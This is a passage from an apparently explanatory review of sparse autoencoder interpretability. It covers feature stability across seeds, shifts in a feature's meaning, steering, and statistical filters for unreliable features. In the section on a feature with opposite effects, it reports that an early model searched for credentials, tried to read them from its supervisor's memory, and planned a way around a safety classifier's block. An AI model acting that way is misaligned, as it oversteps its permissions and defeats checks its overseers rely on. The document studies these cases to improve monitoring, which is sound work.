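Either set can rebuild every point in the plane with at most two active features. The first SAE represents the point (1, 0) as d₁ alone, and the second represents it as e₁ + e₃. d₁ has a cosine of 0.5 with e₁ and e₃ and −1 with e₂, so its best match is 0.5, which is below the threshold. The same is true of d₂ and d₃. By the usual rule, none of the three features has returned, even though the two SAEs cover the same plane.

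The data determine whether one of the two dictionaries has a lower loss. If activations are spread evenly around the plane, rotating the whole dictionary leaves the average loss unchanged, so the result of training depends on the random starting weights. If activations lie only along d₁, d₂ and d₃, the first dictionary needs one active feature where the second needs two, so the first has the lower loss.

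The threshold also affects the result. If the second dictionary were rotated by a random angle, d₁ would have a match about 76% of the time, even though nothing in the data favours its direction. With four evenly spaced vectors instead of three, the nearest one is never more than 45 degrees away, so every feature would have a match whatever the rotation. Dictionaries can differ more in larger subspaces. In 16 dimensions, a dictionary could have 32 features, two pointing in opposite directions along each of 16 perpendicular axes, and a suitable rotation would leave every feature with a best match of only 0.25.

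Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known vectors, 20 of which lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Features for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the subspace they covered was more similar between seeds than expected by chance. The group cautions that this shows one way instability can arise and doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

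### Concepts that need several dimensions

Real models seem to store some concepts in several dimensions. The days of the week form a circle, and colours form a curved surface that combines hue and lightness. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) also found curved arrangements for age and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. Gradually moving an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to that for "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, so the arrangement affects what the model does.

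They describe three ways in which an SAE can represent such a concept. In capture, a small fixed group of features is active for every value of the concept, and the strengths of those features give the position on the curve. In shattering, each feature covers one stretch of the curve, such as a single day, and the stretches hardly overlap. In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole concept.

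In artificial data with 48 known shapes, the SAEs moved from shattering through capture to dilution as more features could be active at once. Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on Llama. For a typical concept, adding features kept improving the reconstruction even when there were already many more features than dimensions the concept occupies, which indicates dilution. When the concept was calendar years, most SAEs had some features that respond to the last digit, and so become active every ten years, and others that respond to the decade.

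A curve can be divided into stretches in several equally good ways. Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should therefore expect different seeds to give different but equally valid dictionaries. This fits the subspace results well, but it is an interpretation of earlier work, since their main experiments compare SAE designs and sparsity levels, not seeds.

If this is right, a group of features returns when training is repeated, and researchers need a way to find its members. Similarity between base vectors was a poor guide. Statistics on which features tend to be active together, or tend not to be, grouped the features for colours, days and temperature much better.

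### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs to check one takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single training run which features would return in others. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each k, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other SAEs with the same k. After a billion tokens, 64.2% of features were stable at k = 64, 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

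Dead features explain only part of the collapse in stability at k = 256. They made up 69% of the dictionary, leaving roughly 2,500 live features, and only about 16% of those were stable. With 256 features active on each token, the average live feature was active on about a tenth of all tokens. A code this dense only weakly constrains which directions training finds.

Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, also found that a higher k makes TopK features less reproducible. This seems to conflict with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that many SAEs mix concepts because their L0 is too low. Both can be true, since a low L0 may produce the same mixtures in every run. Choosing the k that gives the most reproducible features could therefore be a mistake.

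Lim and colleagues gave a simple classifier six statistics about each feature, including how often it is active, how strongly, and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing. At k = 64, the classifier reached 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone.

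The best single predictor of whether a feature would return, at 0.816, was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's base vector and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more likely to return. The researchers had expected the opposite, because there should be more ways to arrange the features in a crowded region.

One possible explanation is that crowded features are too easy to match, as in the plane with four vectors. To test this, Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features are active on the same tokens. The typical correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. The correlation was even higher for the most crowded features, so the matches seem to be genuine.

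Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that shared subspaces don't explain their result. It is good evidence that their stable features are individually reproducible. But Gerasimov and colleagues proposed shared subspaces to explain the unstable features, which this test didn't cover.

The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after the researchers rescaled the six statistics for the new model, but 0.414 without rescaling, which is worse than guessing. All these scores exclude rarely active features and those that matched in only one of the two other SAEs, so sorting a complete dictionary would be harder.

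### Why the percentages differ

An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately may still have features that would change with more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a match in the reference SAE rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at much smaller amounts of data.

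*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE with only 15 features, trained on whole sentences from a reasoning model. Five training runs with different seeds shared 93% of their features on average.

These percentages measure different things:

| Study | SAE | What counts as a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK, 131,072 features, Llama 3 8B | Base vector and encoder row, in one other SAE | 30% |
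| Gerasimov and colleagues | TopK, 16,384 features, GPT-2 | Base vector, averaged over 95 other SAEs | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | TopK, 8,192 features, Pythia-70M, k = 64 | Base vector, in both of two other SAEs | 64% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | BatchTopK, Gemma 2 2B, 50 million tokens | Base vector and encoder row, in an SAE trained on ten times as much data | 29% |

Some of the differences may come from the matching rules alone. If a feature has probability p of having a match in one SAE, it has probability p² of having a match in both of two SAEs. The GPT-2 features have an average probability of 0.75, so between 56% and 75% of them would pass Lim and colleagues' rule, which requires a match in both. Lim and colleagues' own result of 64% falls in that range, so the two results may agree better than they appear to.

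The measured share of unstable features can differ considerably even between similar SAEs. For dictionaries of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, Gerasimov and colleagues classed about 10% of features in layer 7 as unstable, while Paulo and Belrose found no counterpart for about 35% in the sixth feedforward layer. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder rows to match, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The 30% for Llama was measured with the same stricter rule, but on a larger model with a much larger dictionary, so it doesn't show how much each of these factors matters.

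The three studies that compare seeds fed each SAE the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this makes matches more likely. If so, completely independent runs would produce fewer matches. Ghosh and colleagues compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data, not with different seeds. In two of their three example pairs, the matching features have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the two runs started from the same weights.

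### Is there a true set of features?

A complete list of a model's features is possible only if the model has a definite set of them. Paulo and Belrose doubt that it does. They regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations, and expect people could always divide its categories further. Peng and colleagues think a definite set exists and that current SAEs find part of it.

A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues gives conditions under which SAEs trained on different amounts of data end up with the same features. One is that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Another is that all dictionaries with the lowest loss contain the same features, apart from their order. If only the first condition fails, better training could recover the missing features. If the second fails, dictionaries with different features can reach the same lowest loss, so further training won't guarantee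 a single set.

The rotated vectors in the plane show how the second condition can fail. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, found that matched features from different seeds had an average cosine of only about 0.35, and it describes the dictionaries as different but equally valid. Low similarity alone doesn't show that they are equally valid, because one dictionary might still have a lower loss. The unstable features that remained in GPT-2 after 10 billion tokens are somewhat better evidence, although training could also have stopped short of the lowest loss.

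However, about half of the features in GPT-2 returned in at least 95% of the SAEs, which would be hard to explain if the choice of features were arbitrary. Peng and colleagues also found features shared by two embedding models, even though the models come from different companies. Of the 131,072 features in each model's largest dictionary, only about 11,000 (8%) had a counterpart in the other model's dictionary with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. These include features for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and comments in source code.

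Changes to the training method can also make features more reproducible. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each encoder row more closely to its base vector, which made both ReLU and TopK SAEs more consistent between seeds. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that a different sparse-coding method reproduced the overall structure of a dictionary better on CLIP, a model of images and text. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how researchers train SAEs rather than from the model they study.

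Greater consistency doesn't show that the features are right, though, because the easiest way to make two runs agree is to give them the same seed. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google's team used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, so similarities between those SAEs may partly reflect their shared starting weights.

Much of the disagreement stems from one assumption in Peng and colleagues' proof that the true dictionary is unique. The proof assumes that any group of the dictionary's vectors, up to twice the number of concepts that can be active at once, is far from linearly dependent. Three vectors in a plane are always dependent, so the theorem does not apply to the plane example. It also would not apply to the days of the week if the model has seven separate vectors for them in two or three dimensions.

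Peng and colleagues reply that curved structures don't count against their theory. A circle can also appear when the features for neighbouring days tend to be active together, even if their base vectors point in unrelated directions. The seven days would then need about as many dimensions as there are features. Bhalla and colleagues found that a few dimensions describe most of the curved concepts they studied, which favours their own account for those concepts. Neither group has shown what share of a model's concepts are like this.

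Each view could be right about different features. Training can find the same features repeatedly when the data favour particular directions. Otherwise, only the subspace may be well defined, in which case no single dictionary would be correct. Comparing the losses of dictionaries that disagree would help to distinguish these cases, but the dictionary with the lowest loss could still be wrong, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simulation showed.

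## Does a feature keep its meaning across contexts?

A feature's meaning can also vary within a single trained dictionary. Its encoder row and base vector stay the same, but unrelated kinds of text can activate it, and adding the vector can affect the model's output differently in different texts.

### Strong and weak activations

Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature became less specific at low strengths, but most of its activations were still on Arabic. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature in a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, whose meaning changes more completely with strength. In the top 70% of its activation range, it activates inside docstrings, the explanatory notes in Python code. At lower strengths, it activates in many kinds of text that aren't code.

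The researchers tried to remove weak activations by training binary dictionaries, in which every active feature has a strength of exactly 1. They worked mainly with transcoders, which are built like SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Binary features had higher explanation scores on average. But some were active on more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, while no feature in the ordinary version was active on more than 10%. When they weighted each feature's score by how often it was active, the binary version often scored lower than the ordinary one.

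Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information in weak activations had moved into the very frequent features, and that some polysemanticity can't be removed. Their results are mixed on this. In the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary version scored higher even after weighting (0.80 versus 0.66 on the fuzzing task), but that comparison used only one seed.

### Adding an adjective to a noun

A yellow shovel is still a shovel. If an SAE splits activations into separate concepts, adding the word "yellow" should bring in new features and leave those for "shovel" active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives for each. They put every phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which features were active on the noun itself. The share of features lost is

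R = |A₀ \ Aₖ| / |A₀|

where A₀ is the set of features active on the bare noun, Aₖ is the set active on the noun after k adjectives, and A₀ \ Aₖ contains the features in the first set that are missing from the second. If 50 features are active on "shovel" and 20 of them are inactive on the same word in "yellow shovel", R is 40%, however many new features appear.

In Gemma 3, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, R was typically between 20% and 60%. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and in deeper layers it switched off about half of the noun's features. But in simulations with independent concepts, wide enough SAEs kept nearly all the expected features when two concepts occurred together.

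The researchers ran the same SAE on activations from earlier layers to check whether the lost features had been active there. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 60% of them had. The encoder values of about 80% of these had fallen close to zero on the noun, rather than becoming strongly negative. In Mistral 7B, nearly all of them were negative, so features are not lost in the same way in both models.

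Bolik and colleagues considered several causes:

- In TopK SAEs, new features have to displace old ones. This isn't true of the JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 3, which lost features too.
- Absorption could explain some of the losses. The Gemma 3 SAEs were trained in a way that reduces absorption, yet they lost about as many features as the others. This is weak evidence against absorption, because the other SAEs belong to different models.
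- Overlap between base vectors could push some features below their thresholds. Adding random base vectors to Gemma's activations did switch features off, but mainly in the early and middle layers, whereas the losses from real adjectives grew with depth.

The lost features were almost as easy to describe as the others. GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored descriptions for up to 100 lost features per layer, and did the same for features that stayed active and for randomly chosen ones. The lost features tended to have the lowest average scores, but the differences were often within the error bars.

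These results show that a list of active features isn't simply a list of an object's properties. The activation on a noun also carries information about grammar and about what might come next, so losing half of the features for "shovel" doesn't mean that those features are unreliable. For example, a feature for nouns that directly follow "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between them. The researchers didn't sort the lost features by concept, so we can't tell how many represented the object itself.

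### Reversals during a conversation

Longer contexts can reverse what a direction in the activations indicates. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B by training a simple classifier on the model's activations to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They included examples in which a user had told the model it was "opposite day", so that the direction wouldn't merely reflect which answer the model was supposed to give.

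They then replayed a conversation in which an AI model discusses its own consciousness. On general science questions, true answers still scored higher along the direction. On questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the answers labelled false scored higher. This reversal was much weaker when the context was clearly a science-fiction story. Adding the same direction to the activations could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

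Lampinen and colleagues see this as a challenge for SAEs, which rely on a direction keeping its meaning throughout a context. But they tested directions found with labelled examples, not SAE features. An SAE trained on many long conversations might learn separate features for what is true in general and what is true within a role, though nobody has shown that it would.

### When the training data or the model changes

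The choice of training data affects which features an SAE learns, as Peng and colleagues showed with dictionaries for different text collections. It also affects how well the features score in evaluations. Ghosh and colleagues compared two ways of selecting a limited set of activations for training. Random selection did better on reconstruction and on tests that intervene in the model. Selecting for diversity favoured activation vectors with large norms and often raised explanation scores. The data that make features easiest to describe may therefore not be the data that best preserve what the model does.

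If developers train the model further but keep the old dictionary, the dictionary's labels can become outdated. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 4 to the activation, in the same direction as a feature's unit-length encoder row, and the feature activates above a threshold of 3. If further training turns the concept's direction by 45 degrees, the encoder's value falls from 4 to about 2.8 and the feature stays inactive, even though the model represents the concept as strongly as before. Changes in later layers can also give the feature's base vector a new effect while the same text still activates the feature.

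Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a large commercial model, gives some evidence that a feature's meaning can change. It describes an SAE trained on one version of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so a rise or fall in a feature's activation couldn't by itself explain a change in behavior. Anthropic didn't report how many features changed or by how much.

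### What activates a feature and what it does

Arad and colleagues found that what activates a feature often doesn't match its effect on the output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, trace the two sides of a feature directly from the weights, without running any text through the model. For feature i and token t, they calculate

input score = eᵢ · vₜ

output score = N(dᵢ) · uₜ

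Here eᵢ is the encoder row, dᵢ is the base vector and N is the model's final normalisation step. The vector vₜ represents token t at the input, and uₜ is the vector the model uses to score t as the next token. The first score indicates which tokens tend to activate the feature, and the second indicates which tokens the feature makes more likely.

A feature passes Liu and Deng's test if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and in how the model represents their meaning, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, an average of 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one reference layer.

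In Llama 3.1 8B, the pass rates on the input and output sides changed in opposite directions with depth. On the input side, the rate was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. On the output side, almost no features passed in the early layers, but over half did in the last layer. Gemma 2 doesn't show this split, probably because it uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens.

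To check the output scores, the researchers switched off passing features, each on the text that activated it most. For comparison, they switched off a failing feature that made a contribution of similar size at the same position. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, the passing feature had the larger effect on the score of its top token.

Other features mainly affect attention, the mechanism by which a token draws information from earlier tokens. Some change which earlier tokens a token attends to, and others make later tokens more likely to attend to it. Switching off a feature of the first kind changed the relevant attention pattern at least 43 times as much as switching off a comparable feature, taking the median in each test. A description based on tokens would miss what such a feature does.

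### Are interpretable features better for steering?

If a feature's label described its effect as well as its trigger, the easiest features to interpret should also be the most useful for steering. At the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Their SAE had 65,536 features. They scored a feature's interpretability by how well its activations across many images matched a concept from a fixed list, and its steerability by how well steering with it produced that concept in the output. A feature counted as high on either measure if its score was above average:

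| | High steerability | Low steerability |
|---|---|---|
| High interpretability | 18.84% | 19.87% |
| Low interpretability | 25.03% | 36.26% |

In total, 38.7% of features were interpretable and 43.9% were steerable. If the two properties were unrelated, 17.0% of features would have both, which is close to the observed 18.84%. Interpretability is therefore a poor predictor of whether a feature can steer the model.

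The percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. When the researchers lowered the steerability cut-off from the average to a threshold based on the model's own neurons, the share of features with both properties rose to 29.14% and the share with neither fell to 17.86%. But at that cut-off, about 28% would have both by chance, so the relationship between the two properties is just as weak.

Steerability also seems to depend on the model that receives the vector. Kulkarni and colleagues trained additional features to match named concepts in both LLaVA and UnCLIP, an image generator. Across the 1,329 shared concepts, the steerability scores correlated at only 0.06. The two systems use different image encoders, though, so the vectors weren't identical.

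The relationship between explanation quality and steering is somewhat stronger when whole SAEs are compared. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To score steering, a language model judged whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation between average explanation score and steering score was 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher explanation score steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and mostly weakened as the SAEs became less sparse.

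Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed how concentrated the model's predictions were on a few tokens. This more than doubled the average steering score in each model, and SAEs with higher explanation scores did not have larger percentage gains than the others. But they didn't compare explanation scores with the steering scores after selection, so this result doesn't support their conclusion that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the most effective features. An SAE that already steers well needs a larger increase in its score to achieve the same percentage gain.

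### One feature with opposite effects

Turning a feature up can even suppress the behavior that its label describes. In one session that Anthropic observed, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was supposed to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it didn't have the credentials to sign. After the user replied that it had managed this before, the model searched the system for credentials, then tried to extract them from the memory of the process supervising it. A feature for unsafe or risky code was active on and off throughout, and most strongly when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

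The researchers had the model continue the session repeatedly, with different amounts of the feature's base vector added or subtracted. Both changes made the model search less for credentials. After subtraction, it continued the task by ordinary means and didn't consider reading the memory. After a moderate addition, it often called the task unsafe and refused to continue.

In some other settings, for which Anthropic published no data, adding a moderate amount of the feature made the misaligned action more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. The company suggests that such features represent both the forbidden act and its negative associations. A small increase could then make the act more salient, while a large one triggers a refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature support this, since all were negative and intense, including "hateful" and "disgusted".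 But the overlap is small, with cosine similarities of at most 0.13.

Steering also adds the vector at every token, unlike the feature's normal activity, so we can't tell from the experiment exactly what the feature's own activations contributed to the original session.

### What a label can still tell a user

The label "unsafe and risky code" was still useful, because the feature was most active when the model turned to its riskiest method. Users can infer from a label what a strong activation is probably about, as long as someone has checked the label on similar text and on the same version of the model.

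A feature's activity doesn't show whether the model treats an act as wrong. In one session, a safety classifier blocked a dangerous permissions setting, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active, although the text the model was writing mentioned neither. A separate tool that translates activations into sentences indicated that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked evading a check, not a judgment that doing so was wrong. Features can also become active when a model is only reading about a subject or writing fiction about it, so the company filtered out such cases when it used features for monitoring.

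The label also doesn't predict what will happen when someone changes the feature's strength. In the credentials session, a researcher might have concluded that the feature promotes the search after only subtracting the vector, or that it suppresses the search after only adding it. Finding out requires both adding and subtracting the vector, at several strengths and in the context where the feature will be used.

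## How are features without a stable meaning found and excluded?

Nothing in a dictionary marks which features have a stable meaning, so researchers apply a series of filters and interpret only the features that remain. The filters that are easiest to run usually come first. Researchers have no standard thresholds, and each filter also removes some good features.

### Counting activations

A single pass over a sample of text gives a count of how often each feature is active. This takes little more compute than running the model, and the counts are enough to apply three filters.

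Dead features are the easiest to remove because there is nothing to interpret. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of counting a feature as dead if it activates on fewer than 0.01% of tokens, or one in 10,000. A feature for a town mentioned once in 100,000 tokens would then count as dead, although a sample of 10 million tokens would contain about 100 examples of it. The number of features that appear dead also depends on the text sampled. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), 5% of the features in one large SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

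A limit on activation frequency excludes features that are active on so much text that their activity carries little information. Without a limit, these features can displace others from the selection. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), ranking features by frequency selected only features whose top token was "the".

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied an SAE on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They discarded features with an activation density above 0.85 and those active in fewer than ten proteins. Of 150 sampled features, 141 passed. The sample came from features with fairly low activation frequencies, which may be why the screen removed so few.

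A strict limit on how often a feature may be active can remove useful features. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for features linked to the sentiment of film reviews, and the most strongly linked feature was active on 74% of the sentences.

Researchers also require a minimum number of activating examples, because a pattern in two or three passages may be a coincidence. The minimum varies widely:

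- *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) requires four passages.
- *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses SAE features to compare language models, requires ten activations.
- Tian and colleagues required 15 passages from 2 million tokens.
- Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, required 30 documents.

Without a minimum number of activations, rare features can look misleadingly good. One common score divides a token's frequency when the feature is active by its overall frequency. In a sample of a million tokens, a feature active once, on a word that occurs once, scores 1,000,000. A feature active on all 1,000 occurrences of a name, and nowhere else, scores only 1,000, although the evidence for its meaning is far stronger.

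Together with a check that features stay active on shortened text, this filter excluded 35% to 79% of features in Tian and colleagues' study, depending on the SAEs. Many of the excluded features may simply represent rare concepts. A larger sample would recover some of them, but finding 15 examples of a feature active on one token in a million takes about 15 million tokens.

### Setting a minimum score

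Researchers set a minimum explanation score to remove features whose activity a language model can't predict from their descriptions. Joh and Yu kept a feature if its F1 score was at least 0.8 on 30 documents that activated it and 30 that didn't. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.7 in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Their score is a correlation between predicted and actual activation levels, so the two thresholds aren't comparable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in explanation scores to choices in the scoring procedure. A threshold that works with one procedure may therefore be too strict or too lenient with another.

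Dugan and colleagues' results suggest that the filter helps somewhat. They built classifiers that use SAE features to recognise AI-written text, then had a language model rewrite documents to remove whatever a feature's description named. If the descriptions are right, these rewrites should change the classifier's output most for the features that matter most to it. The correlation between a feature's importance and the effect of the rewrite was higher after filtering in all six comparisons, rising in one case from 0.69 to 0.80.

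A feature that passes the filter can still have a description that is too broad. Dugan and colleagues informally checked a set of descriptions and found that about half were too broad to some degree. The filter also removes good features. Tian and colleagues read features that had low explanation scores but responded reliably to new examples, and most of them looked interpretable.

Jedryszek and Crook instead used an intruder test, in which a language model judged sets of five protein segments. To pass, a feature needed an accuracy of 0.5, compared with 0.2 for guessing. Only 17 of the 141 features passed.

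The judge also needs to be tested on features whose meaning is already known. On 20 features known to respond to a single amino acid, it scored 0.17 at first, when it was limited to 16 tokens per answer, and 0.97 when the limit was raised to 512. Without this test, the researchers might have concluded that nearly every feature in the dictionary was uninterpretable.

Even the working judge mostly detected which amino acid the feature was active on. A simple rule based only on the amino acids was right in 36.3% of trials, and the judge in 34.3%. The test may therefore reject features whose meaning depends on context. One feature scored 0.42 and failed, although its activations on histidine and cysteine fell on known zinc-binding sites about six times as often as expected by chance.

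Testing the 141 features cost $28.76, or about 20 cents each. The yes-or-no tests described earlier cost less than a tenth of a cent per feature.

### Requiring features to reappear

Another filter keeps only features that reappear in SAEs trained with different random seeds. This removes features that are accidents of a particular training run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these features matter less to the model on average.

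Jedryszek and Crook compared each feature's base vector with its partners in two other SAEs and required an average cosine similarity of 0.5. Only 17 of the 141 features met this threshold. Nine of those 17 (53%) passed the intruder test, compared with 12% of all 141. Testing only features that reappear would reduce the estimated cost of judging the full dictionary of 2,048 features from about $420 to $43. The $43 excludes the cost of training two more SAEs, which would probably exceed the $28.76 spent on the sample. Predictors that need only one training run, such as those of Lim and colleagues, avoid this cost.

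The filter also discarded eight of the 17 features that passed the intruder test. One of these is active on a histidine in a short sequence that is important to the function of certain enzymes. It detected 9 of the 23 copies of the sequence in the data and was active nowhere else in proteins that contain the sequence. Three features for zinc-binding sites also passed the intruder test but did not reappear.

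Keeping only features that are active mostly on one amino acid worked better. This rule selected 25 features, including 14 of the 17, and needed only one SAE. But Jedryszek and Crook thought of it after seeing the results, and it may succeed only because amino acids influence the judge so strongly.

### Checking by hand

People can catch errors that an automated score misses, but they are slow. At two minutes per feature, checking 10,000 features would take more than 300 hours, so people usually check a small selection.

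Jedryszek and Crook worked out by hand what each of the 17 descriptions implied and compared this with existing protein databases. The databases supported every claim about amino acids, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about context. For example, one feature was described as leucine or isoleucine at the end of a helix. It was active only on those two amino acids, but no more often at the ends of helices than elsewhere. Such a feature may still have a stable meaning that its description gets wrong.

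Anyone who looks at enough examples can find a pattern in almost anything. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* therefore uses one part of the data to decide what a feature means and another to test that interpretation, and compares each feature with three controls of similar average activation. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) adds a final test of whether changing the feature affects the model's output.

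### Features that pass by chance

Testing thousands of features can produce hundreds of false positives. Suppose a researcher tests all 16,384 features in a dictionary for a link with sentiment, using a test with a 5% false positive rate. If no feature has a real link, about 819 will pass. If 1,000 pass, only about 190 of them are likely to have a real link, assuming the test detects every real link.

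In Jedryszek and Crook's data, the number of features that pass depends heavily on the choice of test. Besides requiring an accuracy of 0.5, they recorded which features did better than guessing at the 5% significance level. Of the 141 features, 61 passed this weaker test, compared with about seven expected by chance. Most of the 61 therefore probably reflect some real pattern, but it can be faint, since a feature with 42 trials, the median number, needs only 14 correct answers to pass.

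One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 16,384 features, each would have to pass at a level of about 0.000003, which would exclude many features with real but weak links. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the selected features.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks features by p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no link. It can select r of m features at a false discovery rate of q if the r-th smallest p-value is at most qr/m. For example, selecting 500 of 16,384 features at a rate of 10% requires the 500th smallest p-value to be about 0.003 or less. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) used this procedure to choose candidate features. The procedure's usual guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests,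 which is a concern for SAEs because their features are often correlated.

### The knockoff method

Enkhbayar controlled false discoveries by giving each feature an artificial counterpart, called a knockoff. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but Enkhbayar generated it without the sentiment labels. If a feature predicts sentiment no better than its knockoff, its apparent link to sentiment may be due to chance.

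The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and the SAE had 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-70M. The method needs more sentences than features to estimate the correlations reliably, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 features with the highest average activation. Let X be the table of their activations, with each column centred on zero, and let Σ be its covariance matrix. The knockoffs are

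X̃ = X(I − s Σ⁻¹) + UCᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, U is random normal noise, and C is a matrix chosen so that CCᵀ = 2sI − s²Σ⁻¹. The number s controls how much each knockoff differs from its original. For a single feature with a variance of 1 and s = 0.95, the knockoff is 5% of the original plus noise. But if two such features have a correlation of 0.9, s can be at most 0.2, and each knockoff then has a correlation of 0.8 with its original. It is much harder to show that a feature is better than a near copy of itself.

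Enkhbayar then trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all 512 features and their knockoffs together. The statistic for feature j is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ and β̃ⱼ are the weights that the classifier gives to the feature and its knockoff. If the feature has no real link with sentiment, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false. The threshold τ is the smallest t for which

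(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 of the 512 features passed. By the formula, at most 11 features had a value of −0.158 or below.

The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the tested features carry no information about sentiment. Two features that carry the same information can also make each other look unnecessary. The limit on false discoveries is itself approximate, because the knockoffs imitate normally distributed data, whereas SAE features are often exactly zero. The 512 tested features are less than 2% of the dictionary, so rare features had no chance of selection.

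The method tests whether a feature is linked to one label, not whether that is its only meaning, so a feature that responded to both praise and Korean text could easily pass.

### Selecting by effect on the output

For steering, what a feature does to the output matters more than what activates it. Arad and colleagues therefore filtered features by output score, their measure from the first section. After turning a feature up, they take whichever of its 20 most promoted tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

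P = (1 − r/V) p

The output score is P with steering minus P without steering. For a token near the top of the ranking, the term in brackets is almost 1, so a score of 0.01 means steering raised the token's probability by about one percentage point. The calculation needs only one short run of the model per feature.

A cut-off of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features in the two Gemma 2 models. Arad and colleagues measured steering by counting how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 without filtering and 1.1 to 1.4 with a cut-off of 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This measure somewhat favours the filter, because both use the same list of tokens.

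AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test because a language model judges the text. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published SAE results, but their unfiltered features also scored higher than those results. Filtering with a cut-off of 0.1 raised their score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

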